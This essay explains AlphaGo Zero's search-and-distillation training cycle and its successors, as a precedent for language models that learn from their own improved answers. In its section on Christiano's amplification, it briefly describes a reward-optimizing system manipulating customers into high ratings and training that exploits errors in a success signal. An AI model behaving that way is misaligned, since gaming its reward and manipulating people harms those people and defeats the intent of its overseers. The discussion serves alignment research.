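# AlphaGo Zero as a precedent for language models that learn from their own improved answers

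## Training a model on its own improved answers

In October 2017, the AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind's earlier Go programs had begun by imitating strong human players, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and the rules of the game, played against itself, and became the strongest Go program in existence within 40 days. Its training repeated two steps. First, a search through possible continuations found better moves than the program's neural network (a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers) would have picked without searching. Training then adjusted the network to pick those better moves itself, and the next search used the adjusted network.

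Developers can train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a similar cycle. The model works on a problem at length, a check selects the good results, and training makes such results easier to produce next time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for rapid improvement, but also lists ways language models could fail to repeat it. The gains might level off early, each new model might need to be much larger than the last to absorb what the last one worked out, each step might take too long, or the engineering might take years. The comparison was still being discussed in 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Eric Jang, a roboticist who had been rebuilding AlphaGo, on topics ranging from the basics of Go to automated AI researchers.

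A policy is the part of a system that assigns probabilities to the possible next moves or next words. The suggestions above a phone's keyboard come from a policy that, after "see you", gives "tomorrow" a high probability and "giraffe" a very low one. A value estimate is a prediction of how likely the current position, or a half-finished solution, is to end in success, similar to the percentage chance of winning that broadcasters show for each team at half-time.

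In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions without being shown the right one and receives a score. Training then makes high-scoring actions more probable.

Amplification means spending extra computation to get better answers from a model than it gives immediately. Similarly, a shopper who guesses the total price of a full basket can get a better answer by taking the time to add up the prices on paper. Distillation trains a model to give directly the answers that an amplified or larger model used more computation to reach. A child does something similar after working out seven times eight by repeated addition often enough to remember that it is 56.

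A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Asked whether a family can afford a car, it lists the income, rent and loan payments line by line before answering. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, made the approach famous. Its score on a difficult mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation on each question.

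### The cycle in general form

Forethought writes the starting model as M0. In the first step the developers amplify M0, which for AlphaGo Zero meant letting a search procedure consult the network over and over before each move. M0 with search plays better than M0 alone and costs far more to run. In the second step they train a new model, M1, to predict what M0 with search would have chosen. M1 may simply be M0 after some more training, as it was in AlphaGo Zero. Then they amplify M1, train M2 to match the result, and carry on. One amplification step followed by one distillation step makes a round, and the whole procedure fits on a line:

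M(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(M(n)))

A hypothetical example shows where the progress comes from. Suppose M0 solves 40 of 100 puzzles when it answers immediately and 60 when it has a minute for each. Training on those 60 solutions produces M1, which solves 55 immediately, slightly short of the 60 it learned to imitate. Given the same minute per puzzle, M1 solves 70, ten more than M0, because it starts from better first guesses and wastes less time on hopeless ideas.

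The cycle is useful only if distillation generalises. M1 has to do better on puzzles that did not go through amplification, not merely memorise the 60 solved ones.

### Expert iteration and capability amplification

Two groups outside the AlphaGo project arrived at this cycle independently, for different purposes. The first, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), published *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* in May 2017, five months before DeepMind's announcement. They called their method expert iteration and split the problem of choosing good actions into planning and generalisation. A tree search, which explores possible continuations branch by branch, does the planning and serves as the expert. A neural network generalises from the expert's plans to positions that the search never examined. The network then guides the next search, so the expert improves as well. They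 applied the method to Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero as an approximate form of policy iteration, an older algorithm that alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and using that estimate to improve it. The paper calls AlphaGo Zero's search a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes a policy and produces a stronger one.

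Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, came to the cycle through his work on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. He had proposed capability amplification in 2016, and on 19 October 2017, the day after DeepMind's announcement, he pointed out how it matched AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. A system that skillfully pursues a slightly wrong reward can do great harm. For instance, a system rewarded for reported customer satisfaction may learn to manipulate customers into giving high ratings.

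Christiano saw a way around this in the structure of AlphaGo Zero, which repeats an improvement step until it approaches a fixed point, a policy that the step no longer changes. If an improvement step made a policy more capable and left its aims intact, repeating it would turn a modest system with roughly the right aims into a powerful one that still had them. He thought that letting the system think for longer might be such a step. Tree search toward a simple real-world goal would not be, in his view, because it would optimize for the goal as written, including its flaws.

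One way to "think for longer" about a question is to break it into smaller ones. For example, a system might fail to answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person can ask it how much of each dissolves in a litre, get back 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and conclude that sugar dissolves better. The person and several calls to the system have together answered a question that the system could not answer in one call. Distillation then trains the system to give that answer directly, which frees the person to ask harder questions.

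In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this into an algorithm and tested it on five toy problems. One problem was to find where a given item ends up after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated k times. A model that can handle 8 shuffles can handle 16 with two calls, the second starting from the position the first returns. Once the model has been trained to do 16 in a single call, two calls reach 32. The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers.

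The experiments support the loop itself but provide little evidence about how it would work on real-world questions. A hand-written program, rather than a person, broke the questions into smaller ones, and the researchers chose problems that break up cleanly. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments do not show whether people can break up messy questions, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better.

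They also say that their method differs from expert iteration mainly in having no external objective. In Go, the rules settle who won. In the transit example, the standard for a good answer exists only in how a person chooses the smaller questions and weighs the replies. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes expert iteration as reinforcing a training signal that already exists, and iterated amplification as building one from scratch. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that iterated amplification therefore lacks a form of grounding that AlphaGo Zero has. However badly both sides play a simulated game of Go, one of them eventually wins, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Someone replied, conceding that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this respect and more likely to be stable.

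Alignment depends on telling a lack of ability from a wrong aim, and this is also hard to do in Go, where the only visible measure of a program is how many games it wins. One program might play every move to win and still lose to middling amateurs. Another might lose just as often because it skillfully steers games toward symmetrical patterns of stones instead. The second kind is not hard to build, since a tree search can run on position ratings that follow any arbitrary standard.

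A mild version of this can happen inside AlphaGo Zero. If its value estimate rates a bad position as good, the search favors moves that lead to it. The program then does badly in those games, and further training lowers the rating. Search and game results together improve both the program's ability and its aim. Distillation copies imperfectly and loses a little of both, but the program still improves because the gain exceeds the loss. If the same is true of Christiano's scheme, distillation need not preserve a model's aims perfectly, as long as the next amplification would correct the errors. That is much harder to be sure of without a final score to expose them.

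### When the gains run out

How far a model can improve by training on its own improved answers depends on how the gain changes from one round to the next. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain after each of the first four rounds is 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 points, and it never exceeds 20. In general, if the first gain is g and each later gain is a fraction r of the one before, with r below 1, the total can never exceed g/(1 − r). If every round adds 10 points, the total has no limit.

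In an intermediate case, gains shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that the total has no ceiling. If round n adds 10/n points, for example, the total eventually passes any target, but the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the target.

| Rounds completed | Total if each gain is half the last | Total if round n adds 10/n | Total if every gain is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
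| 3 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 10 | just under 20 | 29.3 | 100 |
| 100 | just under 20 | 51.9 | 1,000 |

The first few rounds are a poor guide to whether improvement will level off. If the first round adds 10 points and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, three rounds add 27.1 points, compared with 30 if the gains don't shrink. A noisy test could easily miss that difference, even though the total gain would always stay below 100 points in the first case and would grow without limit in the second.

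The gain in a round is what amplification adds minus what distillation loses. If extra computation adds 12 points and the new model captures all but 2 of them, the net gain is 10 points. The cycle can therefore stall either because extra computation no longer finds anything better or because the model can no longer absorb what it finds. AlphaGo Zero seems to have stalled for the second reason. According to Forethought, it levelled off when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. The search was still finding far better moves than the network chose alone. At the end, the program rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

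In this arithmetic, ten rounds give the same total whether each takes a day or a year, so a claim about speed must state the length of a round as well as the gain.

### Five conditions

Go offered this kind of training five advantages that other subjects may lack. The list below is one interpretation of the Go case, and a training cycle might work without one of these advantages or with a substitute for it.

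1. An exact simulator is a program that says precisely what follows from each action. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero the full rules of Go, so its search could look many moves ahead without ever being wrong about what the board would look like.

2. A cheap and correct signal of success lets the developers score millions of attempts and trust the scores. If the signal contains errors, repeated training will favour whatever answers happen to exploit them.

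3. A bounded domain has fixed limits on what can happen: Go has one board and a known set of legal moves, and AlphaGo Zero's games ended after 722 moves at the latest. Within such limits, lessons from one round keep applying in the next, whereas an open-ended subject can always produce a situation unlike anything in training.

4. The amplification step must reliably beat the raw model, because distillation can only pass on an improvement that exists. The margin can be small, and Christiano and colleagues reckon that ten copies of a model working together would still provide a useful lesson if they did only 10% better than one.

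5. The tasks must get harder as the model improves, or it will soon have nothing left to learn from them. Self-play takes care of this in Go, since a stronger player also faces a stronger opponent, while Christiano and colleagues had to arrange it, enlarging their toy problems each time the model reached 85% accuracy.

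## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go from search and self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Chess programs had long judged positions with hand-written rules, such as adding up the pieces. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that approach failed in Go, where the strength of a group of stones depends on the rest of the board.

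AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, whereas DeepMind's three earlier programs all learned from human games first. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

### The network and the search

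AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. It takes as input the current board position, the previous seven positions, and the colour that plays next, and it outputs a policy p and a value estimate v. The policy consists of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value estimate ranges from −1, a certain loss for the player about to move, to +1, a certain win. A v of 0.2 corresponds to winning 60% of the time.

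Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations and concentrates on those that look best. The current position is the root of a tree, and each legal move is a branch to a new position. For every branch, the program stores three numbers: the probability the policy gave the move (P), the number of times the search has taken the branch (N), and the average value estimate of the positions beyond it (Q).

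Silver and colleagues call one trip through the tree a simulation. It has three steps.

1. From the root, the program follows the branch with the highest Q + U. It does the same at the next position, choosing for both players, until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. It runs the network on that position. The policy supplies P for the new branches, and the value estimate judges the position itself.
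3. It adds one to N for every branch on the path and updates each Q with the new estimate.

The term U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

U = c · P · √(total visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

The constant c sets how widely the search explores. At first, a move with a high P gets a large bonus. As the search visits that move more often, the bonus shrinks and Q matters more.

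Older Go programs judged a position partly by playing fast, random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped these games and relied on its network's value estimate (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

In training, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then converted the visit counts into search probabilities, written π, so a move with a quarter of the visits got a probability of 0.25. Visit counts are more reliable than Q alone, because a move that the search has tried only twice can have a high average by luck.

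For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program sampled its move from π, which kept the games varied. After that, it played the most-visited move. It also mixed random noise into P at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search would sometimes try moves to which the network had given low probability.

### The training target

When a game ends, the rules settle who won. Every position from the game then goes into storage with its search probabilities π and a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce this quantity:

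l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part measures the error in the value estimate, v. If v is 0.2, the error is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss. The v with the lowest average error is the average result, which is 0.2 for positions that lead to a win 60% of the time.

The second part is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's own, which is lowest when p equals π. Christiano interpreted this part as distillation. The last part penalises large values in θ, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games. Its constant c, which is different from the c in the search rule, was 0.0001.

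Suppose a position has only three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives A the highest probability, but the positions that follow B turn out better, so B gets most of the 1,600 visits.

| Move | Network's probability p | Visits | Target π | π − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 400 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,100 | 0.6875 | +0.3875 |
| C | 0.2 | 100 | 0.0625 | −0.1375 |

With the search constant set to 1, the bonus U at the end of this search is about 0.05 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.08 for C. C has the largest bonus because the search has rarely visited it. C would score higher than B if its average value came within about 0.07 of B's.

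The cross-entropy is −(0.25 × ln 0.5 + 0.6875 × ln 0.3 + 0.0625 × ln 0.2), or about 1.10. Its minimum is about 0.78, reached when the network's probabilities match the target exactly. The minimum is above zero because the target spreads its probability over three moves. Training can therefore reduce the cross-entropy by at most about 0.32.

The network computes p from a raw score for each move, and a training step changes those scores in proportion to the last column of the table. B's score goes up, while A's and C's go down. The network uses the same θ for every position, so the step also makes moves like B more likely elsewhere on the board and in other games. The next search of a similar position starts with B as the most probable move and can use its 1,600 simulations to examine the opponent's replies to B. If one of those replies refutes B, the search will find it sooner, and the next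 target will give another move a higher probability than B.

The 2017 paper leaves unclear whether the training target changes after move 30, when the program starts always playing the most-visited move. If it does, the target in the example would become 0, 1 and 0, and the network would no longer learn that A was the second-best move. Facebook's reconstruction of the program, described in *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), kept the proportions throughout.

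### Rounds of less than an hour

Self-play, training and testing ran at the same time on different machines. In each iteration, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself. Training drew batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the new network played 400 games against the best one and took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. The Modern Descartes blog post *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) points out that 55% is two standard deviations above an even score, so a network that was no better would rarely pass.

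The first training run produced 4.9 million games in about three days, which is 196 rounds of 25,000 games, or one every 22 minutes. The second produced 29 million games in 40 days, or one round every 50 minutes. Silver and Hassabis describe the improvement in each round as small, but AlphaGo Zero improved quickly because it completed more than a thousand rounds in six weeks.

It's less obvious how the cycle starts, since the first search uses a network with random weights. Modern Descartes suggests that the value estimate learns first. In random games, the side with more stones on the board tends to win, and the network can learn this from the results alone. The search then favours captures because they lead to positions with a higher v, and the policy learns from the search to capture.

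Tian and colleagues had a related hypothesis, that the network would learn the endgame first and the opening last, because a program playing at random gets true scores only near the end of a game. Their measurements only partly supported this. The opening lagged behind, but the network learned the middle game and the endgame at almost the same rate.

### The two runs

The first run used a network with 20 residual blocks. A residual block is a group of layers whose output is added to its input, which lets information pass through a very deep network. After three hours, the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its moves reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had trained over several months.

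After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the 2016 match in Seoul, with two hours for each side, and won 100 games to 0. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. During training, it found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and in some cases it later switched to variations that professionals did not know.

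For the second run, DeepMind doubled the network to 40 blocks and started again from random moves. After 40 days, the program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm and network design, but was first trained on human games and used some hand-designed descriptions of the board.

Silver and colleagues tested the use of human games more directly by training a 20-block network to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. On a separate set of professional games, it chose the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the 20-block network trained by self-play. Yet the self-play program, which started out weaker, was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours.

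| Test on professional games | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

According to the paper's main text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting winners, but the paper's figures, in the last row above, show the opposite. These figures also fit the results better. A program can choose moves that professionals would not and still judge more accurately who is ahead.

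In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, Satinder Singh, a University of Michigan computer scientist who was not involved in the work, said that a learner that imitates people can at best match them. The experiment fits that view, although the human-trained network learned from amateur games and might have become stronger with professional ones. ELF OpenGo offers some separate evidence, because it kept improving for a long time after its agreement with professional moves levelled off at about 46% early in training.

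Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from the design of its network. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games and used the same search with each. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older layers with residual layers added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and the value estimate in one network, where AlphaGo Lee had used two, added about 600 more. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves, but its value estimates were better.

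These are large effects, given that the final AlphaGo Zero rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. Since all four networks used the same games and search, the gains reflect how well each design learned from the search results. The success of this kind of cycle may therefore depend as much on progress in network design as on the cycle itself, and the residual design came from image recognition.

### How much the network absorbed

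DeepMind's final tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's network without its search, playing the move with the highest probability. This version was rated 2,130 points below the full program, which under the rating formula means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the full program.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
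| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Distillation had made the network alone, used once per move without search, nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 program. The network would win about three games in eight against AlphaGo Fan, which needed a search on 176 GPUs, the graphics chips on which most neural networks run, to play at its level.

Training never made the network superhuman without search. After 40 days of training, the network alone was still much weaker than AlphaGo Lee, which the program with search had overtaken within 36 hours in its first training run. In the puzzle example of the previous section, each new model almost matched the amplified model that it learned from. The Go network stayed far behind the search that it learned from, but the cycle still worked because the network was used to guide the next search. A slightly better policy wastes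 fewer simulations on bad moves, and a slightly better value estimate makes each simulation more informative. A language model that followed the same pattern would improve from round to round but would still need long reasoning for its best answers.

The ratings can't be used to calculate what percentage of the search's strength distillation recovers, because the Elo scale has no natural zero. They also overstate the gap because the tournament allowed five seconds per move, about twelve times as long as the training games. The 5,185 rating therefore comes from a deeper search than the network had learned to imitate.

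Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of search simulations still raised their finished program's rating by about 200 points, and they concluded that the size of the network was limiting its strength. The program benefited more from extra search when it played White, which gets a bonus of 7.5 points for moving second. With twice as many simulations as its opponent, it won 80–90% of games as White and 55–75% as Black. The advantage from extra search as Black shrank towards zero as both sides searched more.

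### Where the improvement levelled off

AlphaGo Zero improved fastest at the beginning. The first run went from random moves to the level of AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours. The second run, with a network twice as deep and 40 days of training, ended 1,446 points above that level. Spread over the second run's 1,160 sets of games, those points come to between one and two per set.

Ratings from self-play can mislead because a program gains points whenever it beats the version just before it, even if it has become worse against older versions. Silver and colleagues included results against human players to keep their scale realistic. They reported smooth progress without the forgetting that researchers had feared. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that ELF OpenGo's strength against fixed opponents went up and down throughout training. A rating method that compared many versions at once revealed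 a decline that the ordinary self-play rating did not show.

In ELF OpenGo's final stage, Tian and colleagues trained their network for another 500,000 batches with smaller adjustments and saw almost no gain. This is consistent with Forethought's view that the network had stopped getting better at predicting the search. But Tian and colleagues also suggest that the latest networks may have been so alike that their games contained little new to learn. A larger network would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

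Later programs show that there was still plenty of room to improve at Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which overtook ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later KataGo networks trained for over 15,000 GPU-days and were stronger still. Eric Jang had AI agents run many of the experiments in rebuilding AlphaGo, and in *AutoGo* he reports a model that wins 77% of its games against a recent KataGo release, a lead of about 200 Elo points.

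*Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* quotes a prediction by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, about AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. He thinks that with more computation, a new version would beat the old one 100–0, a still newer one would beat that version 100–0 a couple of years later, and so on for at least the rest of his life. The record in Go so far supports a weaker claim. A single run with a network of fixed size levels off within weeks, and larger networks with more computation then improve further over years.

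### What the self-play cost

AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs in its match against AlphaGo Lee, but its training used far more. Almost all the computation went into generating training games, and the 2017 paper does not give the number of machines that did this. Modern Descartes calculated that about five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds per move, would take roughly 6,000 days on one machine, so finishing in three days required about 2,000 TPUs. Aja Huang, a co-author of the paper, confirmed the number.

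*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) estimates that the same run used 6,380 TPUs, mainly because it assumes that each move took four TPUs instead of one. By that estimate, at Google's March 2018 rental prices, the first run would have cost about $3 million and the second $35 million. With Huang's figure, the first run would have cost slightly under $1 million. In *Zero performance*, a programmer on a computer Go mailing list calculated that the second run would take about 1,700 years on a home machine.

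| Run | Chips for self-play | Length | Games | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | about 2,000 TPUs | 3 days | 4.9 million | about 16 TPU-years |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | unpublished | 40 days | 29 million | about 190 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 16 days | 20 million | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, 2019 | up to 28 GPUs | 19 days | 4.2 million | about 1.4 GPU-years |

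The figure for AlphaGo Zero's second run is extrapolated from the first, allowing for six times as many games and a network that takes twice as long to run. The ELF OpenGo figure covers the 13 to 14 days up to its final model. TPUs and GPUs differ in speed, so the table shows orders of magnitude rather than exact ratios.

ELF OpenGo took nine days to reach superhuman strength. An earlier prototype won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals. It had 50 seconds per move, while the professionals could think for as long as they liked.

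KataGo, by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, then reached ELF OpenGo's level with about a fiftieth of the computation. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that KataGo's 19-day run took little more than three days, on slightly less hardware, to pass the result of a one-week run from earlier the same year.

Several of Wu's improvements address the problem that a whole game gives the value estimate only one result to learn from, win or loss, and a lucky win counts as much as a deserved one. Wu had the program search deeply on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, which produced more finished games for the same computation. He also trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, so that after a loss it could learn which area it had misjudged. In shorter test runs, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength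 without the score and ownership predictions, and 1.37 times as long with a fixed search depth.

The first success needed resources that few organisations had, but less than two years later one programmer could match it with a few dozen chips. This matters for forecasts about language models, because a similar drop in the compute needed for each round of training would let the same hardware run many more rounds. Wu's efficiency gains depended partly on features specific to Go, such as ownership of points, which he found helped even late in training.

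### The five conditions in Go

Go met all five conditions from the previous section, though DeepMind's engineers had to help it meet some of them. The simulator was exact and needed very little computation. ELF OpenGo's game engine processes a move in about a millionth of a second, so almost all the computation goes into the network. But DeepMind had to choose which rules to simulate. Human scoring conventions don't give a clear result if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories, as early training games often did. AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give a definite score for any board, and played its matches under Chinese rules.

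The program could also score its own games, and the result of a finished game was always right. But DeepMind saved time by ending self-play games early when one side resigned, which introduced errors because a side could resign a game it could have won. DeepMind played a tenth of its games to the end to measure these errors and kept them below 5%. In ELF OpenGo, the network at one point overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the training games became less varied. More training on those games could have made the bias worse. Training on equal numbers of Black and White wins prevented this.

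*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives Go about 10^170 legal positions and about 250 possible moves per turn. The second run's 29 million games contained only around six billion positions, so the network had to generalise to nearly every position it met. Go's fixed board and rules helped, as did two features that Modern Descartes considers special advantages of the game. A network designed for images suits a square grid on which a pattern of stones means much the same thing wherever it appears, and programmers had spent ten years refining tree search for Go.

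The search beat the raw network by a wide margin, but only because it was long enough. Wu notes that a search with too few simulations mostly repeats the network's own preferences, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn. In informal experiments, the best number for training the policy was not far from 800 simulations per move. The value estimate needs more games, so fewer simulations per move would be better for it. Wu mixed deep and quick searches to address this conflict.

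Self-play made the games harder as the network improved, but the opponent always had the same blind spots as the network. Ladders are one of the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. In a ladder, one player threatens capture on every move and the other keeps escaping by one step, and a single stone on the far side of the board can decide the outcome. Tian and colleagues tested their own network, ELF OpenGo, on 100 ladder positions and found that it still made mistakes near the end of training, even with four times the usual search. ELF OpenGo nevertheless beat every professional it faced. Other researchers later trained an opponent that defeated KataGo by exploiting weaknesses that self-play had not removed.

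## AlphaZero, MuZero, AlphaStar and KataGo: the method under harder conditions

Go met all five conditions, so AlphaGo Zero's success can't show which of them the method needs. Later game programs provide some evidence, because most of them lacked something that Go offers. AlphaZero played games that suited its network less well. MuZero searched without knowing the rules, and AlphaStar played a game with hidden information and far too many options to search. KataGo had all of Go's advantages, but researchers still found a way to beat it almost every time.

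### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

A Go position stays essentially the same if the board is rotated or reflected. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward. A chess queen can also cross the whole board in one move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that almost the same algorithm still worked for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and return to the board.

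AlphaZero simplified AlphaGo Zero in several ways. It trained on one version of each position instead of eight rotated and reflected copies. Its value estimate predicted the average result, with a draw counting as 0, instead of the chance of winning. AlphaZero also dropped the test that a new network had to pass before it took over self-play, and instead generated all the games with a single network that training updated continually. The search ran 800 simulations per move, half as many as before, with nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go.

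Each game still needed its own training run from random play, so the network that learned chess could not play shogi. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported repeat matches under stricter conditions in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, first run |
| Training time, 2017 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
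| Training time, 2018 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| 2017 match (100 games) | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| 2018 match | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% | won 61% |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. It trained that quickly only because 5,000 TPUs played the training games in parallel; a single TPU would have needed more than two years to play them.

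The first chess match was controversial because each program had exactly one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that Stockfish normally saves time for critical moves. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quoted a similar complaint that most competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game. In a statement that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, Romstad also said that DeepMind had used a year-old version with more search threads than anyone had properly tested. According to chess24, critics also thought that Stockfish had too little hash memory, which stores positions it has already analysed.

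Silver and colleagues answered most of these objections in the 2018 match. They gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. AlphaZero also won matches against a January 2018 version of Stockfish and a version with a library of prepared openings. If a draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64% in the original match and 57% in the 2018 match, equivalent to leads of about 100 and 50 Elo points. The original conditions may therefore have doubled its apparent lead, but AlphaZero was stronger in both matches. The hardware still couldn't be equalised, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish can't use.

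AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network had learned enough about chess to replace most of the search that a conventional program needs. In DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that conventional programs can play aimlessly in positions without a calculable solution, and that AlphaZero is at its best in those positions.

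AlphaZero's results suggest that symmetry and a close fit between the board and the network are helpful but not necessary. Even in Go, the simpler AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps and had eight times as much data from each game. But chess and shogi, like Go, have exact rules, a fixed board and an undisputed result, so these results don't show whether the method works without them.

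### MuZero: searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves and to recognise the end of a game. For many practical problems, nobody can write down such rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a model that the program learned from experience. Their program, MuZero, has three functions, which they trained together:

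1. The representation function, h, converts what the program observes, such as a Go board or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
2. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network did for a real position.

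To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and g three times, then uses f to evaluate the result. The hidden state only has to contain what the program needs to predict the policy, the value and the reward, so it doesn't have to describe the board in a way a person could read.

Training compares these predictions with games MuZero played. Suppose White loses its queen two moves after a certain position in a stored chess game. Training applies h to that position and then g five times, using the next five moves from the game. At each step, it compares the predicted policy with the visit counts from MuZero's search at that point, and the predicted value with the game's final result. If the states g produces don't reflect the loss of the queen, the later value estimates will probably be too high for White, and training adjusts all three functions to reduce the error.

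MuZero had a list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for the positions it simulated. Its network quickly learned to give illegal moves almost no probability, because its training games contained none.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, its learned model still worked as well as the exact rules when searches lasted ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%. The previous best program, R2D2, which learned without planning ahead, had a median of 1,921%.

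Searching during play helped MuZero less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose only slightly with more simulations and stopped rising at about 100, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. MuZero played well even when it chose actions from its policy alone, so distillation had captured most of the benefit of search, which never happened in AlphaGo Zero. Search was still important for training. In Ms. Pac-Man, a version that learned without search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

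MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, while the human tester scored 4,753. A player has to complete a long series of correct actions before earning any points, so a program that starts with random actions may never find a success to learn from. A correct signal that is easy to compute is useful only if early attempts sometimes succeed.

MuZero could search without a simulator, but it still needed one for training, because the game software supplied every new screen or board and every score. For each Atari game, it trained for 12 hours on 20 billion frames, more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A second version reused old games by searching them again with the latest network. It needed 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, but its median score was lower, at 731%. Developers can't compress ten years of experience into 12 hours if it can only come from a physical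 robot or a medical trial, however well the program plans.

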